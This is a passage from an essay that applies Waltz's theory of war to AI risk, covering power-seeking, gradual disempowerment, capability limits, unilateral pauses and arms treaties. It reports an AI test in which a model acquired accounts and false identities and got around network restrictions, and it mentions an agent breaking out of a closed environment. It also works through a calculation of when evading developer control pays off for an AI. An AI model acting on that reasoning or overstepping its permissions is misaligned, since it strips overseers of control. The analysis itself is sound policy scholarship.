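The article is more useful in its main argument, which is that no government will let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, because political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have this authority, and a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI could still make nuclear war more likely by helping missiles maneuver around sensors and defenses. Leaders have traditionally had 15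 to 30 minutes to respond to a reported attack, and such missiles could leave them fewer than ten. If this is right, AI would affect nuclear war much as railroads affected the crisis of 1914, and the models' dispositions would matter less.

### Power as a means

Mythos 5 acquired accounts, false identities and a way around some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI thinks it did so to complete its task, and a system can do that without wanting power for its own sake. A more general argument is that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them whatever its final goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that whether a system does so depends on the system and the constraints around it.

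The argument resembles Waltz's answer to Morgenthau, that states under anarchy would compete for power even if they wanted only safety. In both, actors with very different aims behave alike because their situation makes power useful.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the situation matters. Suppose an AI system's goal has a 90 percent chance of success if the system accepts its developer's control, because the developer wants nearly the same thing. If the system tries to evade control, the goal will certainly succeed if the attempt works and certainly fail if it does not. Evasion then improves the goal's chances only if the attempt has a better than 90 percent chance of working. But if the developer wants something quite different, and the goal has only a 10 percent chance under the developer's control, an 11 percent chance of escape is enough. The strength of the safeguards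 is part of the situation, but how far the system's goal differs from the developer's is part of the system's nature, so the argument from usefulness does not remove the internal cause.

Anarchy plays a different role for AI systems than it does for Waltz's states. An AI system could find resources useful even if it had no rivals, just as a man alone on an island would still gather food and tools. It also has an authority above it, since its developer can retrain it or shut it down. States would be safer under a common authority that protected them all, but when an AI system's goal conflicts with its developer's, the developer's authority threatens that goal.

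The resemblance to the third image is strongest if the developer's control is weak and likely to improve. A system that expects stricter control next year has a reason to act now, like Waltz's state A, which attacks before its rival grows stronger. The developer and the system would face Fearon's commitment problem, because the developer could not bind itself to leave the system alone and would have little reason to trust the system's promise to behave.

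AISI's test does not show anything so ambitious. Mythos 5 was pursuing a task that people had given it, and no agent tried to break out of the sealed test environment. Five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action at all, so the situation alone was not enough to cause it. The agents that came across one another's traces cooperated, perhaps because they were all working on the same task.

### Losing influence without a fight

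Waltz's images all explain why groups of people fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger in which nobody attacks anyone. David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, is a co-author.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems can do more and more of what people do, better or more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. People could permanently lose the ability to influence the institutions they live under, even if no AI system seeks power.

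The socialists who wanted to stop the First World War with a general strike were relying on governments' dependence on workers, which AI could remove. A government that raises 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages cannot ignore a general strike for long. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes, and taxes on wages bring in only 10 percent of revenue, the same strike costs the government far less, even if the strikers are just as numerous and determined.

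Some political scientists think that oil has had a similar effect, because rulers who live on oil revenue need less from their citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while rulers still depend on citizens may survive after that dependence ends. Governments also respond to retired people, who do little paid work but vote. Voting rights could still lose their force if the people who hold them have no other means of pressure, though there is little evidence for this.

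Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish handing decisions to AI systems from being disempowered by them. People who hand over decisions may still keep the right to reverse them and the ability to replace the systems. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control, which could happen even if they remained alive and prosperous.

The third image explains some of this process. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose business to a competitor that automates them, and a state that slows the change may fall behind its rivals. They are like Waltz's countries raising tariffs, where each step is reasonable but the outcome is bad for everyone. But the process could also occur in a country without rivals if people preferred cheaper and more convenient services. It fits Waltz's theory less well than it fits Shah and colleagues'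 broad definition of structural risk, in which no single agent is at fault.

Disempowerment also begins at no particular moment, and no party sets out to cause it. This makes Waltz's distinction between efficient and permissive causes hard to apply. An archduke's murder can be the efficient cause of a war, with anarchy as the permissive cause, but thousands of ordinary purchases and staffing decisions do not trigger disempowerment in this way, because together they make up the process.

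### A catastrophe that happens once

Waltz defended the third image by saying it explains why war recurs. But a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers could happen only once, so there would be no recurrence to explain.

Theories of global catastrophe are harder to test than theories of war because researchers can observe only one world. Suppose one theory puts the yearly chance of an event at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If the event is war between two rivals, researchers can follow 50 pairs of rivals for 30 years. They should see about 15 wars if the first theory is right and one or two if the second is, so the record will probably show which theory is better. If the event is a global catastrophe, 30 years without one would have a 74 percent chance under the first theory and a 97 percent chance under the second. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely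 should still give the first a 43 percent chance of being right after those 30 years.

Waltz faced this difficulty with nuclear weapons. He had no record of major wars between nuclear powers to rely on, so he reasoned from what leaders would fear, while Sagan studied near misses. AISI's incident can serve as a near miss for AI, since a human reviewer stopped an attack that the test had done little to prevent. But near misses mostly show how a disaster might start. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe is not evidence for all the others. A failed attempt to plant code in one project is many steps away from a threat to humanity.

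Waltz's reasoning about recurrence can still apply to the opportunities for a catastrophe, which do recur. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each release four very capable systems a year, and that each release has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 9.5 percent, and if one developer stops, it falls only to about 7.7 percent. As with war, removing one possible cause leaves the others in place, and whatever keeps all the developers releasing such systems matters more than the conduct of any one of them. But if one developer were so far ahead that nearly every dangerous release came from it, its decisions and the dispositions of its models would account for most of the risk.

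## Which remedies follow from which cause

Stopping one developer makes sense if that developer causes most of the risk, but it achieves little if the danger comes from whatever keeps all developers racing. Waltz thought a remedy for war could fail in the same way, by treating the wrong cause, and compared this to performing a skillful appendectomy on a patient with infected tonsils.

### How to judge a remedy

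Waltz did not think experience alone could show whether a remedy for war works. When a remedy fails, its supporters can claim that nobody really tried it, as people often said of the League of Nations. When things improve, there are usually several possible reasons, so it may be unclear whether the remedy helped.

Waltz uses four questions to examine the reasoning behind a remedy. Can anyone carry it out, and how? Does it address the cause its supporters blame? Is their account of the cause adequate, or did they choose the cause that was most spectacular or seemed easiest to change? How would the remedy affect other goals, since even the most peaceful people want other things besides peace?

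AI developers have good reason to focus on the causes that are easiest to change. A company can adjust its own filters and tests within days, but it cannot end a rivalry between governments. Shah and colleagues sensibly left structural risks out of a company's plan, but leaving them out does not make those risks smaller.

At the end of the book, Waltz warns that when several causes produce an effect, removing one may not end it, and that attacking one cause while neglecting the others can make matters worse. He writes that as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace, Hitler became more belligerent. Whether a country helps peace by disarming depends on what other countries do.

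Waltz's warning about removing a single cause holds when each cause can do the damage alone, or when another cause replaces the one removed. When harm requires several failures at once, as in the Uber crash, fixing any one of them can be enough to prevent it.

### World government

If anarchy causes war, the obvious cure is a government over all states. Waltz calls this remedy "unassailable in logic" and "unattainable in practice". The American educator Robert Maynard Hutchins had argued that world government was necessary and therefore possible. Waltz replies that showing the need for an institution does not bring it into existence.

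Waltz also feared that people might die trying to unite the world, or succeed and find life under the new government worse than death. The more varied a society's members are, the more force it takes to hold them together, and no society would be more varied than the whole world. Someone who expects a world state to be a tyranny can reasonably prefer separate states despite the danger of war.

The corresponding remedy for AI would be a world authority that could stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever raised a similar objection in *Governance of superintelligence*, an early OpenAI post. They thought that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

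*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban the most dangerous research. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how owners use them. The coalition would not be a world government, and its members could still leave, so anarchy would remain. The agreement would also require the two rival governments to accept inspection of an industry that both consider vital to their security.

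### Keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers

The remedies for misuse of AI are much easier to carry out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention reviewing research before publication so that it does not help people who would abuse it. A developer can also refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are, or offer its most capable model only to selected organizations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

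Restricting access to AI addresses a real cause of misuse by limiting what ill-intentioned people can do. It does not depend on improving human nature, which Waltz thought nearly impossible to change. It is also more practical than Borberg's plan to keep unfit leaders out of power, since a company can turn a customer away without anyone's permission.

The main weakness of withholding a model is that the capability may soon be available elsewhere, so its benefit depends largely on what other people do with the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would lead to ten successful attacks a year, or 30 over three years. Its developer withholds it, but nine months later somebody releases a comparable model that anyone can download. The three-year total falls only to 22.5. If defenders use the nine months to fix half of the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, it falls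 to about 11.

This explanation of the cause is adequate for a lone fraudster but much less adequate for an intelligence service, which can steal a model or pay for its own.

Restrictions also hinder everyone else. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it, so a ban meant to stop exploitation can also prevent repairs. Giving access only to trustworthy users reduces this problem, but someone then has to decide who is trustworthy. When the US government eased its controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it began with American organizations it had chosen, so foreign defenders had to wait.

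### Safety teams and auditors

The most recent American remedy for organizational accidents is a set of promises to the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

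A large company can form a safety team or hire an auditor in a few weeks, but whether this prevents accidents depends on how much power the team has. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager, and appointing one would have been an obvious improvement. OpenAI already had expert testers in April 2025, but it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite their doubts. A safety team in that position needs the power to delay a release based on its own judgment.

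Outside auditors are a remedy for a problem Sagan found in the American nuclear forces, where units played down their mistakes to protect their reputations. An outside auditor has less reason to play down a company's mistakes, though it has some if it wants the company to hire it again. It also depends on the company for information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can limit what the public learns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it extensive access but kept the right to remove anything confidential from the published version. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they rested on removed material. Most of the evidence it found most informative rested on such material. Anthropic said the cuts were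 "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

If that explanation is correct, competition weakened a remedy for an organizational problem. The cuts stopped outsiders from checking METR's reasoning, although METR could still find faults and tell Anthropic about them. A government inspector with confidential access to the evidence and the power to act on it could reduce this difficulty.

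In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a law requiring such evaluators. A law would matter more, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

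Waltz's warning about partial reform applies less here, because a developer that tests more carefully has fewer accidents whatever the others do. A larger weakness is that no Chinese developer has made these promises.

### Agreed limits on capability

The remedy for the race itself is a rule that applies to every competitor. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

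In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November he suggested perplexity as a shared measure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

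Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one sentence and one eighth in another. The reciprocals of these probabilities are 2 and 8, and the square root of their product gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss.

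Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving feedback.

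A limit on loss can miss large differences in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

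Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. A limit on the first stage would also encourage them to work more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to look for better training methods.

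The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, so the countries that signed it competed in building large cruisers instead. Limiting one part of a competition can shift it to a more dangerous part, which is a version of Waltz's second warning.

These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make cheating harder, but it would probably also make it harder to agree on where to set the limits.

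Even with a perfect measure, the limit would have to be enforced. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. The proposal addresses the right cause but lacks a penalty like the one that kept Rousseau's hunters at their posts. Without one, a developer that suspects the others of cheating has the same reason to break the limit as a hunter has to desert.

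American law may also punish developers for agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. They sued under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint consists largely of the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

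Unlike states, these companies have an authority above them, and the plaintiffs want that authority to punish them for making an agreement. The plaintiffs may fail, because American courts do not treat similar behavior alone as proof of an agreement. But that rule gives companies a reason to choose their limits separately, which makes it harder for each to rely on the others.

The suspicion behind the suit is reasonable. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Altman himself said that a slowdown must not look like collusion or an attempt to turn regulation to the companies' advantage, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown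 may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

A limit on capability would not obviously favor the leader, however, because it would bind the most advanced company first and give the others time to catch up. Customers would also wait longer for better models. If Congress set the limit, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But the law would not bind developers in China, which may make Congress reluctant to pass it.

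### When one developer holds back

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, even if it had to pause alone. It dropped that unconditional promise in a February 2026 revision, and listed separately what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

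OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat a year earlier, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's argument has the same form as Waltz's warning that reforming only some of the actors can make things worse. An example with invented numbers shows when it holds. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first to release an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The careful developer's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing one, and its rival's a 20 percent chance. If the careful developer pauses for more safety work, its system's risk falls to 5 percent, but its chance of being first falls from 50 to 25 percent. The probability that the first system released causes a catastrophe then rises from 15 to 16.25 percent.

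| | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk from its system | Risk from the rival's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Only the careful developer pauses | 25% | 5% | 20% | 16.25% |
| It pauses, and the rival becomes somewhat more careful | 25% | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Both pause | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

The pause makes matters slightly worse if the rival ignores it, but only because the rival is much more dangerous. If the rival's figure were also 10 percent, a unilateral pause would lower the overall risk from 10 to 8.75 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause does harm only if the rival's figure is above 15 percent. Every developer has an incentive to believe its rivals are that careless, and if they all believe it, nobody will pause.

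The table also shows that even a weak norm can justify the pause, which is worthwhile if it leads the rival to reduce its own risk from 20 to about 18 percent. Amodei has long argued that good examples spread in this way, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes one way it works. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

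The history of the scaling policy gives this some support. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. The British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason. If companies do copy one another, they may also weaken their commitments when a competitor does.

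Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by building ever more capable models, Anthropic pushes its competitors to hurry as well as to be responsible. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

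Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. In September, he concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must also slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause as early as June, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while, on its own, after an AI agent broke out of a closed environment in September. Constantin reports that the company later said this came "at a real competitive cost". A developer can therefore pause briefly to fix a specific fault, but it is much harder to pause for as long as safety research may need. A promise to stop if the others stop avoids the danger Waltz describes, because nobody has to go first, but it works only if developers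 can tell whether the others have stopped.

### Two treaties without a world government

Rival states have sometimes solved that problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite two agreements that held off the dangers of a new technology, "at least for a while", with no government above the states involved. They say an agreement requires a shared definition of the problem, a consensus on where to draw the line, a technical way to monitor it, and the political means to punish whoever crosses it.

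One example was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might build defenses good enough to stop a weakened retaliation, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. They agreed to limit themselves to two small defensive sites each, and later to one. Each could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

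The treaty lasted 30 years. It allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 because it wanted defenses against missiles from states such as North Korea. No higher authority could stop the withdrawal. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as a response to it. The treaty controlled one effect of anarchy only as long as both governments thought it served them.

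The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has done much better. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

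Countries outside the protocol could not trade in these chemicals with its members, so they lost more trading partners as more countries joined. A common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Industry also found substitutes fairly quickly, and no government expected using them to put it at a military disadvantage. Developers and governments do expect to lose something important if they fall behind in AI, so a limit on capability resembles the missile treaty more than the protocol.

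A limit on AI training would be harder to monitor than a ban on CFCs or a limit on missiles. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Satellites could count missile sites. A satellite can also find a large data center, but it cannot show whether the model in training there has passed an agreed limit.
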